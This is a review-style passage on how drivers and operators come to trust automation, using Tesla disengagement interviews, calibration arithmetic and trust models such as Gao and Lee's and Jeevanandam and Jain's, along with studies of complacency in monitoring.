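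The formula gives the estimate that a driver with a complete and accurate record of failures should reach, so it is a standard for calibration, though people's actual trust may not follow it. The standard also leaves out two things that a driver needs to know.

The count k does not reflect severity, since a wobble within the lane and a drift towards the barrier each add one. A modeller could add a larger number for the drift and estimate harm per hour instead, but the total would then depend mostly on the rarest and worst events, which the driver has probably not yet experienced.

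The formula also ignores how difficult the driving was. If a car has no failures in 95 hours on clear motorway and two in 5 hours of roadworks, the overall rate is 0.02 failures an hour, but the rate in the roadworks is 0.4, twenty times as high. Separate rates for each kind of road would fix this, but each would rest on fewer hours, and the difficult roads would have the fewest. Engineers can create the missing experience, whereas a commuter gets it only when he happens to meet roadworks. In a worked example in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, engineers re-enact a rare traffic scenario 1,000 times on a test track.

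### Takeovers that hide the outcome

So far the driver has known k. Often he does not, because he took over before the system had a chance to fail.

Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's Level 2 system for ordinary streets, about when and why the automation disengaged. Nordhoff sorted the answers into five categories and 35 subcategories. A program then counted mentions of each subcategory by looking for pairs of key terms within ten words of each other. The table adds up those counts.

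| Reason for the disengagement | Subcategories | Mentions | Most frequent subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's own state | 5 | 57 | Frustration, and enjoyment of driving (17 each) |
| The driver's view of the automation | 17 | 516 | Turns other than unprotected left turns (186) |
| The driver's view of other people | 3 | 54 | Passengers' discomfort (28) |
| The automation's detection of the driver's behaviour | 3 | 37 | Driver not monitoring (19) |
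| Conditions beyond the automation's ability | 7 | 495 | Objects and events on the road (149) |

The counts reflect what people talked about, not how often each thing happened. The interviewees were also early adopters from online forums, 91% of them men. The variety of reasons for disengagement matters more here than the counts. Someone who switches off because he enjoys driving, or because his passenger is nervous, learns nothing about whether the car would have failed. Even a disengagement that the car starts can be hard to interpret. One interviewee described the car prompting him to take over on an empty motorway at night, for no reason he could see.

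The failures that drivers anticipated (138 mentions) are the most ambiguous. The driver expects trouble, takes the wheel, and never finds out whether he was right. One driver said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened." Nordhoff concludes that some takeovers may have been unnecessary.

Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers* describes a Google report in which test drivers took over from the company's self-driving cars 69 times for safety reasons. Google replayed each event in a simulator and judged that the car would have touched something in 13 of them. According to 9to5Google, the car would have been at fault in 10 of the 13, and two of those 10 contacts were with traffic cones. If the simulator was right, about four in five takeovers prevented no contact. Many of them may still have been wise, because a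 driver who waits to be certain will act too late. But a driver who counted all 69 as averted collisions would have overestimated the number about fivefold.

An ordinary driver has no simulator, and the answer is hard to get even with one. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the procedure at Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. Its engineers simulate the path the car would have taken with the software it was running that day, and sometimes they must also model how other road users would have reacted.

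Trial-based models have no good way to count a takeover. Suppose a driver lets lane centring handle six motorway merges without trouble and takes over early on four more. Starting from α = 200 and β = 50, the Beta model puts his trust at 0.86 if the modeller leaves out the four takeovers and at 0.56 if the modeller counts them as failures. The car's behaviour is the same in both cases, and neither treatment is obviously correct.

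Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2018) avoided the dilemma by treating intervention as a third outcome, alongside success and failure. Their 222 online participants watched videos of a robot clearing three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Before each attempt, participants could let the robot proceed or pick up the object themselves, and afterwards they rated their trust. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or dipped slightly after interventions. This is roughly what we would expect if people learn little from an outcome they prevented.

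People intervened most often on the wine glass, where a failure lost nine points, and least on the bottles, where it lost none. They therefore gathered the least evidence about how the robot handled the glass, where they needed it most. In a later experiment the robot moved the bottles first and the glass last, and participants intervened on the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in a small test with a real robot. The robot never failed in these experiments, so the extra trust did no harm, but participants had gained it by watching the robot lift bottles. A driver who lets the car steer on easy stretches and takes over for the hard ones may likewise carry confidence from the easy stretches over to the hard ones.

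Caution can also leave a person too pessimistic, as in Lee and See's loop between trust and reliance. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot-stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. Someone who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it avoids it and never finds out. Denrell's later *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who choose the option less often without avoiding it entirely. This fits the driver who leaves lane centring on but takes over early. One of Nordhoff's interviewees stopped using the system for about a month after his car braked violently on an open motorway, so during that time he could not learn whether the braking was a freak event.

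Whether early takeovers make a driver too trusting or too wary of the automation probably depends on how he interprets them. He will overestimate the automation if he ignores the takeovers and judges it only on the easy stretches, and underestimate it if he treats each takeover as a crash he prevented.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose instead that the driver never takes over, watches the whole time, and sees no failure in 100 hours. If failures arrive at a steady rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 100 hours, that chance is 5% when λ is about 0.03, so we can exclude rates above 0.03 an hour with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate after T hours without a failure is about 3/T.

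A rate of 0.03 an hour is one failure in 33 hours. A commuter who drives for an hour each working day would see one about every six or seven weeks, so five months without a failure are still compatible with a car that needs him to intervene several times a year. To exclude a rate above one in 1,000 hours, he would need 3,000 hours without a failure, or 12 years at 250 hours a year. Developers of autonomous vehicles face the same arithmetic on a larger scale, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* lists extensive mileage as a requirement of any argument from failure-free miles.

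The rule also assumes that the driver would have noticed every failure. If he looks away so much that he would miss half of them, 100 hours in which he saw no failures exclude only rates above 0.06 an hour. The rule assumes a steady rate as well. If the rate is different in roadworks, only the hours driven there count, and five hours without a failure exclude only rates above 0.6 an hour, or one failure every 100 minutes.

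With so little evidence, the driver's initial beliefs matter a great deal. If one driver begins with a = 1 and b = 10 and another with a = 0.1 and b = 10, the second expects a tenth as many failures. After 100 clean hours, their estimates are 0.009 and 0.0009 failures an hour. Both have fallen, but the second is still a tenth of the first. More clean hours would not change that ratio, but a failure would bring it closer to one.

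### Rare events learned from experience

A careful driver could accept that his clean record proves little and keep watching. Experiments on choice suggest that most people do not reason this way when they learn about a risk from experience.

The standard experiment uses gambles for money. Some participants read each gamble's payoffs and probabilities. Others see two unlabelled buttons, press them as often as they like to sample the payoffs, and then make one choice that counts. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) pooled 80 data sets in which 4,400 people made more than 45,000 choices after sampling. Participants pressed the buttons a median of 20 times, or 14 when one option was a sure thing. In 36% of the trials, at least one possible outcome never came up.

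An early experiment that Wulff and colleagues cite shows the consequence. People chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is an expected loss of 3.2. When they read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% when they learned the odds by sampling. Those who sampled behaved as if the rare loss mattered less than its probability warranted.

The effect is smaller but reliable across the literature. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) report an average difference between the two groups of 18.7 percentage points when one option is safe and the other risky, and 7 points when both are risky. For rare outcomes, with a probability of 5% or less, the difference averages 13.3 points. A driver's choice resembles the one between a safe and a risky option, because watching the road always takes a little effort,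 while looking away almost always has no consequences but very occasionally has serious ones.

Small samples explain most of the gap. A rare event is usually missing from a short record, so most people see it less often than its probability would suggest and a few see it more often. If 100 drivers each had a car that failed once in 500 hours on average, then after 250 hours about 61 of them would have seen no failure, 30 would have seen one and 9 would have seen more. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of a doctor giving a vaccine that causes seizures in 2 of every 10,000 children. She would have to give 3,466 injections for an even chance of seeing a case. Each driver would need 347 hours for an even chance of seeing a failure, and 2,303 hours for a 99% chance.

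The gap remains even when experimenters ensure that people see each outcome about as often as its probability implies. People who have encountered the rare event therefore still underweight it to some extent, and Hertwig and Wulff suggest that they may rely on a few recent or memorable episodes even after long experience.

These numbers suggest only the direction of the effect in driving, not its size, because losing 32 points in a laboratory is much less serious than a crash, and part of the gap arises because people give rare events too much weight when they read about them. Experience also does not always make people complacent. They may give a rare event too little weight until it happens and too much just afterwards. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who made fewer hard stops, rapid starts and sharp turns after a severe collision. The change lasted at least two months,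 and risky driving rebounded in the third, though not to its earlier level.

### Near misses, wobbles and other drivers' reports

This may underestimate how much drivers learn. They see wobbles, late braking and hesitation at junctions long before they see a critical failure, and they hear what happened to other people. If these signals are informative enough, the lack of trials matters less.

With some systems, drivers can divide continuous monitoring into trials. One of Nordhoff's interviewees remembered Full Self-Driving Beta disengaging every quarter of a mile on a two-mile trip to lunch. Another talked himself through the drive one intersection at a time and noted where the car hesitated, so that he could be ready there next time. A third ran each new software release over the same sections of road and stopped using the release if it did something really bad a few times. These drivers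 had trials because city streets divide into junctions and the system failed often enough to be worth scoring. Feedback becomes scarcer as the system improves and moves to roads without junctions.

Small wobbles could help a driver estimate the rate of serious failures if the two were related in a known way. Suppose that lane centring wobbles once an hour and that one wobble in 100 would turn into a drift if nobody caught it. In 100 hours the driver sees about 100 wobbles, enough to estimate their rate to within roughly 20%. If he knew the ratio of one in 100, he could then estimate the rate of drifts far better than from a record with no drifts in it. But he has no means of learning that ratio, and it may change with the next update. Some failures also give no small warnings, as when a system that steers well does not recognise a stopped lorry.

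Near misses are stronger evidence, but people don't always count them against the system. In interviews with Tesla users, *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) found that some still trusted the car after its braking had made them feel unsafe, because the drive was otherwise relaxing and they could easily take over. According to the study, being able to take over kept them feeling safe. They seem to have judged the car and themselves as a pair. The pair did well only because the driver was paying attention, and trusting the car may make the driver less attentive.

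Other drivers' reports can solve the problem of scale. If a thousand drivers each complete 100 hours without a failure, they have 100,000 hours in total, which by the rule of three excludes rates above one failure in 33,000 hours. But somebody has to record the hours as well as the failures. Ten videos of a car swerving towards a barrier are alarming if they come from 1,000 hours of driving and reassuring if they come from ten million, and a driver watching them online rarely knows which.

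Reports also compete with the driver's own experience. Hertwig and Wulff find that experience often takes precedence when the two conflict. This may help explain why new users of adaptive cruise control, in the on-road study that Walker and colleagues describe, forgot the limitations they had read about in the manual. In five experiments, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) found that warnings worked better when people received them before they began to choose than after a run of safe choices, and not only because the early warnings supplied information sooner. Hertwig and Wulff add that a warning at the outset can establish the safer choice as the default for later decisions. News of somebody else's crash tends to reach a driver after months of uneventful commuting, when it is least likely to change what he does.

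## Models of trust and reliance in continuous operation

A commuter can switch lane centring on or off at any point in a drive, and their trust in it can change from one bend to the next. Several groups have built models for this kind of use. These models take a quantity that varies over time, such as how well the machine is working or how difficult the road is, whereas the Beta model takes a list of successes and failures. They update trust at regular time steps, and most add a rule that turns trust into a decision about whether to use the machine.

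### A threshold between automatic and manual

In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) modelled an operator who can switch between automatic and manual control at any time. They started from decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person's preference drifts as she weighs her options, and she acts when it passes a threshold.

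The model has two inputs, both of which can change over time: how well the automation can do the task and how well the operator can do it by hand. She does not know either exactly, but she holds a belief about each. While she can see the automation at work, her belief about it moves part of the way towards the truth at each step:

new belief = old belief + (1/b₁) × (capability − old belief)

This is the delta rule with a learning rate of 1/b₁, applied to a capability instead of an outcome. The number b₁ describes how clearly the display shows what the automation can do. At 1 the display is perfect, and at 100 the operator barely notices a gradual change. When she cannot see the automation at work, her belief drifts back towards its initial value at a rate of 1/b₀ per step.

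Trust follows belief with a lag of its own:

new trust = (1 − s) × (old trust) + s × (new belief) + random noise

The operator's self-confidence, meaning her trust in her own manual control, follows the same equation as her trust in the automation, with her belief about her own skill as the input. Her preference for the automation is her trust in it minus her self-confidence. She switches to manual control when this preference falls below −θ and back to automatic when it rises above θ. Between these thresholds, she stays in her current mode.

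The table gives a worked example of a fault, using Gao and Lee's values for an informative display (b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27) without the noise. The capabilities are invented. The automation's capability drops from 1.0 to 0.2, while the operator's manual skill and self-confidence stay at 0.7.

| Steps after the fault | Belief in the automation | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Control |
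|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.25 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.35 | Manual |

She would do better by hand from the moment of the fault, but she takes over only at the fourth step. Part of the delay occurs because her belief and trust take time to adjust after the fault. The rest comes from the threshold, which keeps her on automatic for two steps after her trust falls below her self-confidence. In the model, these delays produce the inertia that Lee and See describe.

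Recovery is slower still. If the fault ends just as she takes over, her trust has to climb above 0.97 before she returns to automatic control. That takes seven steps if she can see how the automation is doing while she works by hand. If she cannot, like a driver who has switched off lane centring, her belief can recover only by drifting back to its starting point. With Gao and Lee's value of 50 for b₀ and a starting belief of 1.0, she needs about 160 steps. With a starting belief of 0.95, she never goes back unless random noise pushes her over the threshold. The model therefore gives a mechanism for the hot-stove effect. Gao and Lee simulated both cases, and the results fit Lee and See's explanation of why trust sometimes fails to recover fully.

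Gao and Lee fitted the model to data from 24 people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. Some heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and others heard meaningless noise. Over runs of ten trials, increasingly large faults affected either the automatic or the manual control. Gao and Lee then simulated 100 operators and compared how much of each trial the real and simulated operators spent on automatic. The model accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance in the four conditions. The simulated operators' trust ratings correlated with those of the real operators at 0.73 to 0.90.

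The reliance data strongly support the threshold, but give much weaker support to separate lags in belief and in trust. Real operators spent nearly all of a trial in one mode or the other, and when Gao and Lee set the threshold to zero, the fit in one condition fell from 79% to 6%. Removing trust's own lag (s = 1) lowered the fit only to 77%, and assuming a perfect display (b₁ = 1) raised it to 80%.

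These percentages measure fit, since Gao and Lee chose some of the parameters by searching for the values that best matched the same data. They took the value of s from Lee and Moray's work on a similar plant, where it described how trust changes from one trial to the next, but Gao and Lee's operators can change their minds several times within a trial. The window problem therefore applies here too, because a persistence of 0.5 means something different over four minutes than over a few seconds.

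The model also needs the automation's capability as an input at every moment. Gao and Lee took it from the schedule of faults and held it constant within each trial, but nobody has such a schedule for a car on a public road. Gao and Lee concede that capability has no standard measure and that a single number will seldom describe a complex system. In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) make a similar criticism of Lee and Moray's equation, which works only where a researcher can enter performance and faults.

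### Estimating trust from what the driver does

Asking drivers every few seconds how much they trust a car is impractical, but the car can monitor their behavior. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021) estimated drivers' trust in Level 3 automation in real time with a Kalman filter, a method for tracking a quantity that cannot be measured directly. According to Jeevanandam and Jain's *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026), the filter uses eye-tracking signals, how long the driver has used the system, how well the driver does on a task unrelated to driving, and three kinds of events (correct alarms, false alarms and misses).

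A filter of this kind works in two moves. It predicts the driver's trust from his previous trust and from whatever has just happened. Then it compares the prediction with his behaviour and adjusts it:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (trust implied by behaviour − prediction)

The gain is smaller when the driver's behaviour is a noisier guide to his trust. If the filter predicts 0.70, his behaviour points to 0.50 and the gain is 0.25, the new estimate is 0.65. The update again has the form of the delta rule, but here the car is estimating the driver's trust.

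This gets around the shortage of ratings. A filter like this can keep revising its estimate through an hour in which nothing goes wrong, because it always has data on where the driver is looking and whether they are using the system. But if looking away from the road counts as evidence of trust, nobody can use the estimates to test whether trusting drivers look away more, since the method already assumes they do. The alarms are also still separate events that someone has to classify, so this part of the method resembles an experiment with discrete trials spread out along a drive.

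### One equation for good performance and another for bad

The gradual models discussed so far apply the same rule to favourable and unfavourable evidence, but Williams and colleagues built one that can treat the two differently. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated group of robots searching a square 50 kilometres across for 30 survivors while also doing subtraction problems. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or draw them together to detect survivors more reliably.

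The input is performance, which Williams and colleagues define as the recent rate of finding survivors minus half the average rate since the start. "Recent" means anything from the last five seconds to the last two minutes, whichever fits best. When performance is positive, trust follows one linear equation, and when it is negative, another:

next trust = β × trust + δ × performance + q (good performance)

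next trust = α × trust + γ × performance + κ (bad performance)

Engineers call this a switched linear model. Four further equations only keep trust within the limits of the scale. The supervisor's intervention, here the spacing of the robots, is a linear function of trust, so reliance varies by degree and the model has no threshold at which the supervisor stops relying on the machine.

For the group as a whole, bad performance moved trust about 1.2 times as much as equally good performance (13.6 against 11.1). Williams and colleagues then sorted people into three clusters. They called 59% ambivalent, 33% pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it), and 8%, about four people, optimistic. They sorted people by α and β, which describe how long trust persists, and ignored the weights on performance, so the pessimistic share doesn't measure how many people respond more strongly to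 failures than to successes. In the ambivalent cluster, bad performance has 2.7 times the weight of good performance.

Both weights are negative in the pessimistic cluster, which taken literally means that its members trusted the robots slightly less for performing well and slightly more for performing badly. Their trust more likely changed for reasons that the rate of finding survivors does not capture.

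Williams and colleagues fitted the models to each person's first session and tested their predictions of trust on the second. Models fitted to individuals predicted trust better than a single model for everyone. Models for the pessimistic and optimistic clusters did better still, and Williams and colleagues attributed this to the individual models overfitting the first session. But they compared the largest error in each group, and a cluster of four people has fewer chances of producing a large error than a group of 51, which weakens the evidence for clusters.

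The sampling was also partly time-based, despite the event-based design. The computer updated the search results only when they had changed enough to matter, and participants could report a rise or fall of five points in their trust whenever they liked. But the simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report, so a participant with no change to report for ten minutes still had to respond at least 13 times.

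### Trust, risk and workload on a single drive

The next model comes from driving. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) objected that earlier linear models represented reliance as a percentage of time, although the automation is either on or off at any moment. Their model is hybrid because it combines three continuous variables (trust, perceived risk and mental workload) with a binary choice of whether to use the automation.

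The only input is whether the car is in roadworks. Trust changes once a second:

next trust = a × trust + b × (1 in roadworks, otherwise 0) + c

Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form as trust, each with its own three parameters. The driver uses the automation if his trust is above its threshold, his perceived risk is below its threshold, or his workload is above its threshold. The model describes a driver with twelve parameters, nine in the equations and three thresholds.

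Suppose that a = 0.99, that trust would settle at 0.80 on ordinary roads and at 0.50 in endless roadworks, and that the threshold is 0.70. If trust alone decides, the driver switches the automation off 41 seconds after entering the roadworks. If the roadworks last a minute, he switches it on again 31 seconds after leaving them. If they last only half a minute, he leaves it on throughout.

Under this rule, any one of the three conditions is enough to keep the automation on, so the driver switches it off only when all three fail. If he suddenly feels in danger while his trust is still above its threshold, the model predicts that he leaves the automation on. Jeevanandam and Jain estimated that perceived risk typically changes fastest and trust slowest, so for a driver whose choices depend on both, the slow fall in trust would determine when he switches off. That may describe a considered decision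 to drive by hand for a while, but it poorly describes someone grabbing the wheel because the car is heading for a barrier.

The model also omits the feedback loop between trust and reliance. Trust follows the same equation whether the automation is on or off, so a driver who has switched it off learns as much about it as one who is using it. Jeevanandam and Jain made this assumption to limit the number of parameters and plan to relax it. In Gao and Lee's model, by contrast, the operator has two thresholds and a belief that depends on what she can see, and both keep her in whichever mode she has chosen.

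The data come from 16 people aged 19 to 31, who each made one continuous drive through a simulated city. Jeevanandam and Jain called the automation Level 3, but they told participants to pay attention and be ready at all times to take control, which is closer to the driver's job at Level 2. The simulation paused at some of the junctions so that participants could rate their trust, risk and workload from 0 to 100. The automation never made an error, but nobody told the participants this.

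When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to a whole drive, it matched all three sets of ratings to within a typical error of 10 points for 9 of the 16 people. For 13 people, it also correctly predicted the choice to use the automation more than 80% of the time. For three of those 13, however, the predicted ratings never crossed a threshold, so the model reached that accuracy by predicting that the driver would never change their choice. Among the 12 people whose predicted ratings did cross a threshold, trust alone mattered for six, perceived risk alone for three, trust and risk for two, and trust and workload for one.

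Predicting later behaviour was harder. Jeevanandam and Jain took the seven drivers whom the model described well, fitted it to the first half of each drive and predicted the second. For four of them, its predictions of automation use were right 82 to 100% of the time, and for one of these four it predicted all three takeovers from about five minutes of data. For the other three drivers, the figures were 67, 41 and 36%. Part of the reason is that some drivers' ratings hardly changed in the first half, which left little to fit the model to. The same problem would arise with a commuter whose ratings stayed flat through months of quiet motorway driving.

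### A range of possible values

Jeevanandam and Jain's set-based estimator, from the following year, carries forward every combination of trust, risk and workload that is consistent with the evidence so far, instead of giving trust a single value. It assumes only that errors have a maximum size. A Kalman filter assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and estimating the shape of that curve for one person takes more data than one person usually provides.

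In an example that tracks only trust, a driver's trust could lie anywhere between 0.55 and 0.75. A second later, the equation and the largest allowed error widen the range to between 0.54 and 0.77. The driver leaves the automation on, and his earlier behaviour suggests that he does this only when his trust is above 0.65, so the range shrinks to between 0.65 and 0.77. His next rating may narrow it further. If no value fits both the range and the new evidence, the model is wrong about this driver, and the computer refits the model at his next rating.

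Twenty people did the same kind of simulated drive, again with automation that made no errors. Jeevanandam and Jain used the early part of each drive to fit the equations and a small decision tree, which replaces the three-part rule and shows which of the three quantities affects that person's choices. They left out three people who never changed their use of the automation in that early part and two who crashed. The crashes presumably happened under manual control, but a safety engineer would most want to know the state of mind of those two drivers.

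Jeevanandam and Jain list results for 14 of the remaining drivers. For 11 of them, at least 75% of the later ratings were compatible with the estimated range, but judging by the percentages, each driver probably gave only three to five such ratings. Ratings are also more likely to be compatible with a wide range. All the ratings of four drivers were compatible, but two of their ranges covered more than a third of all possible values. The other two covered 0.4% and 4%, which is a much better result.

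The estimator also forecast whether the driver would be using the automation some time later. Jeevanandam and Jain scored these forecasts on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Looking 15 seconds ahead, the estimator averaged 0.74, a conventional probabilistic filter 0.72, and the equations alone, without updating during the later part of the drive, 0.67. At 60 seconds, the averages were 0.82, 0.76 and 0.68. The estimator's advantage at 60 seconds is encouraging, though scores varied widely between drivers. Oddly, the forecasts improved as they reached further ahead. Jeevanandam and Jain attribute this to the accumulating record of the driver's choices, but the longer forecasts also skip the first part of the test period, which may have been harder to predict.

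### When people choose to rate their trust

All of these models depend on trust ratings, and in most of the experiments participants did not choose when to give them. For example, a driver might rate his trust when the simulation pauses at a junction after a stretch of roadworks. If his trust fell during the roadworks and recovered before the junction, the rating will miss the drop, and the fitted equation will make his trust look steadier than it was.

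In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) had 65 students each direct a robot arm in a simulated space station as it moved coloured blocks from a box to a rack. The students could rate their trust at any time with a slider that stayed on the screen. The arm moved four blocks in each of ten trials. One of its two control programs always put the block in the right place, and the other got it wrong half the time. The screen showed which program was running.

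Students adjusted the slider during 556 of the 2,061 moves they watched (27%). If Dekarske and colleagues had required a rating after every move, most of the ratings would have come from students who felt no need to report anything. A model fitted to those ratings would have treated each one as a new judgement.

Students tended to rate their trust in response to the arm putting a block down. Among the moves they rated, the chance of a rating at any given moment was about seven times higher after the block was down than before (about ten times for the last block in a trial). Neither the arm's success nor the student's level of trust made much difference to the timing. Some students rated well before the block reached the rack, apparently because they could see where it was going. If trust had been measured only after the outcome, these changes would have been attributed to the outcome, although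 the students had already made up their minds.

Most ratings came during the last of the four moves, perhaps because students wanted more evidence first, or because nothing was hurrying them then. After the first three moves, ratings dropped off about ten seconds after the block was down, when the next move began. So even when people can use a slider at any time, their ratings follow the timing of the task, and Dekarske and colleagues' task was still divided into trials. Lane centring has no comparable endpoint. If people mainly rate when something finishes, a driver with a slider might leave it alone for the whole hour, and a modeller could not tell whether his trust had stayed the same or he had stopped thinking about it.

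### Events the experimenters still had to define

Each of these models updates trust more often than once per outcome, but most still need an experimenter to divide continuous operation into segments.

| Model | What changes trust | What the experimenters had to define | Did the machine perform badly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Lee | Capability of the automation and of the operator | Four-minute trials, with a set fault size | Yes, on a schedule |
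| Azevedo-Sa and colleagues | Alarms | Which alarms were right, false or missing | Yes, through its alarms |
| Williams and colleagues | Recent rate of finding survivors | A running score, and a pause after 45 seconds without a rating | Yes, by degrees |
| Jeevanandam and Jain, hybrid model | Roadworks | Where the roadworks were, and at which junctions to ask for ratings | No |
| Jeevanandam and Jain, set-based estimator | Roadworks | The same | No |

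Williams and colleagues' model needs the least input because the computer calculates performance from the search itself. But this requires a score that the supervisor can watch, in their case the number of survivors found, and a driver has no equivalent. Jeevanandam and Jain's model comes closest to the commuter's situation, and for that reason its equations have no term for an error by the car, and their data could not have been used to estimate one.

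None of these studies fits one model to both trial data and continuous data. The equations would allow it, since most are relatives of the delta rule, but the modeller would have to give every rate a unit of time. A persistence of 0.99 per second leaves 9% of a change in trust after four minutes, while a persistence of 0.5 from one four-minute trial to the next leaves 50%. Both values look reasonable in their own experiments but imply very different speeds of forgetting. Having the same people judge short clips of a car's driving and then supervise that car for an hour could show whether a single rate fits both settings or whether people learn differently when nobody tells them that a trial has ended.

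### A car that drives and also gives advice

All the models above give a person one level of trust in the machine at a time. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, questions whether that is enough for conversational cars, where the same voice assistant may suggest routes, explain hazards, remember the driver's preferences and steer. A driver may accept its route suggestions but refuse to let it handle a difficult merge, and a single trust rating would hide the difference. Good advice might also lead the driver to trust its driving more. Feng presents this as something to investigate and offers no new data.

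Muir and Moray found that distrust spreads within a component. This gives some reason to expect distrust to spread between a route planner and steering that share a single voice, since the voice makes them seem like one component even if different software runs them.

Feng doesn't conclude that every function needs its own trust value. One value can produce different choices if each function has its own threshold. If a driver's trust is 0.7, and he follows route advice above 0.5 but hands over a merge only above 0.8, he will take the advice and do the merge himself. A single value fails when experience with one function changes his use of that function alone. If the car botches a merge and his trust falls to 0.4, the model predicts that he will stop taking its route advice too. If he keeps following its directions, the model needs two values, perhaps with changes in one partly affecting the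 other. Jeevanandam and Jain's equations could represent both values, though their own model sets the links between trust, risk and workload to zero.

Conversation also makes the evidence that estimators use harder to interpret. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead, and he glances up and says he is ready. The glance may mean that he has understood the scene, or only that he did what the car asked. A filter fitted to drivers' glances in cars that don't speak could therefore give a wrong estimate, and might need refitting with a record of what the car said.

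Feng proposes varying the quality of the advice and of the driving separately, while keeping the presentation the same, and recording what people delegate, how they monitor the car and how they respond when it reaches its limits. If a run of good restaurant suggestions leads people to hand over harder manoeuvres, a single trust value will describe them well, but their reliance on the car's driving will be badly calibrated.

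## How closely people watch automation they rely on

People who supervise automation continuously rely on it mainly by watching it less. A driver who leaves lane centring on for an hour decides once whether to use it, but decides hundreds of times where to look. Most models of continuous operation describe the decision to switch automation on or off, but at Level 2 the decisions about where to look matter more. A driver who watches the road can use a poor system safely by correcting its errors, while one who doesn't may crash even with a good system.

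### What gaze, hands and takeovers show

Gaze is the most direct measure of watching. Researchers film drivers' faces or track their eyes, and usually report the share of time their eyes are off the road. That share doesn't distinguish many short glances from one long one. A driver who takes twelve one-second glances at his phone in a minute has his eyes off the road 20% of the time, and so does a driver who spends twelve seconds of that minute reading one message. At 110 km/h, the second driver covers about 370 metres without looking at the road. Many studies therefore also report how long single glances last. Neither measure shows whether drivers take in what they see, and some crash while looking straight at the hazard.

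Hands are easier to record but harder to interpret. Volvo designed its Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, for drivers who keep at least one hand on the wheel, so taking both hands off suggests overreliance. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off, so doing so in a Ford isn't evidence of overreliance. Video can also be ambiguous. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed people driving Volvos for four weeks. One participant often steered with a leg, which was sometimes hard to tell from not steering at all. This participant accounted for 87% of the hands-free driving with adaptive cruise control in one group during the second half of the trial.

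Takeovers show when a driver stops relying on the system, but a driver who doesn't take over may be satisfied, undecided or unaware. In *Do you trust me?*, Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) had 36 people ride for about two hours in a car that seemed to drive itself on parts of a public route, while an experimenter in the back seat steered. They told participants they didn't need to watch the road in the most automated mode, as at Level 3. On a test track, the car then braked or swerved to avoid a cardboard box. Two of the 34 people with usable video took over, but 37% of those whose car braked and 27% of those whose car swerved reached for the steering wheel.

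Nearly everyone relied on the car completely if reliance is judged by takeovers, but about a third seemed, from their hands, to be preparing to stop. Participants also knew that the experimenter behind them could take control if necessary, so some may have been relying on the experimenter.

### Failures that people miss in the laboratory

The best-known evidence that people watch reliable automation too little comes from flight simulation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 24 people do three tasks at once: keep a target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel by hand, and monitor an automated system that checked engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice and correct any malfunction the automation missed.

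The automation caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and alternated between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose automation varied. The gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they detected nearly all the malfunctions the automation missed, whether or not its reliability varied.

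Competing work therefore seems to matter as much as the automation does. People with three jobs shifted attention away from the one that seemed settled, and varying reliability kept the automated job from seeming settled. Models that use only the record of successes and failures have trouble explaining this result. The Beta model ignores the order of outcomes, so it would predict that trust in the alternating automation falls somewhere between trust in the two constant kinds. It doesn't explain why people would watch the alternating automation so much more closely.

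The automation in that experiment missed either two or seven of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes, far more failures than a driver meets. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to the driver's situation, with automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session, in either the first or the last ten minutes. Only about half of the people who also had the other tasks to do noticed the failure. They were more likely to miss it when it came late, which fits the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during a long, uneventful watch. The estimate of one half is rough because each person had only one failure to detect, and the failure harmed nobody.

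Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator with three tasks cannot watch the gauges all the time, and she will miss some failures even if she checks them as often as their failure rate warrants. To call her complacent, a researcher has to know how often she should have checked.

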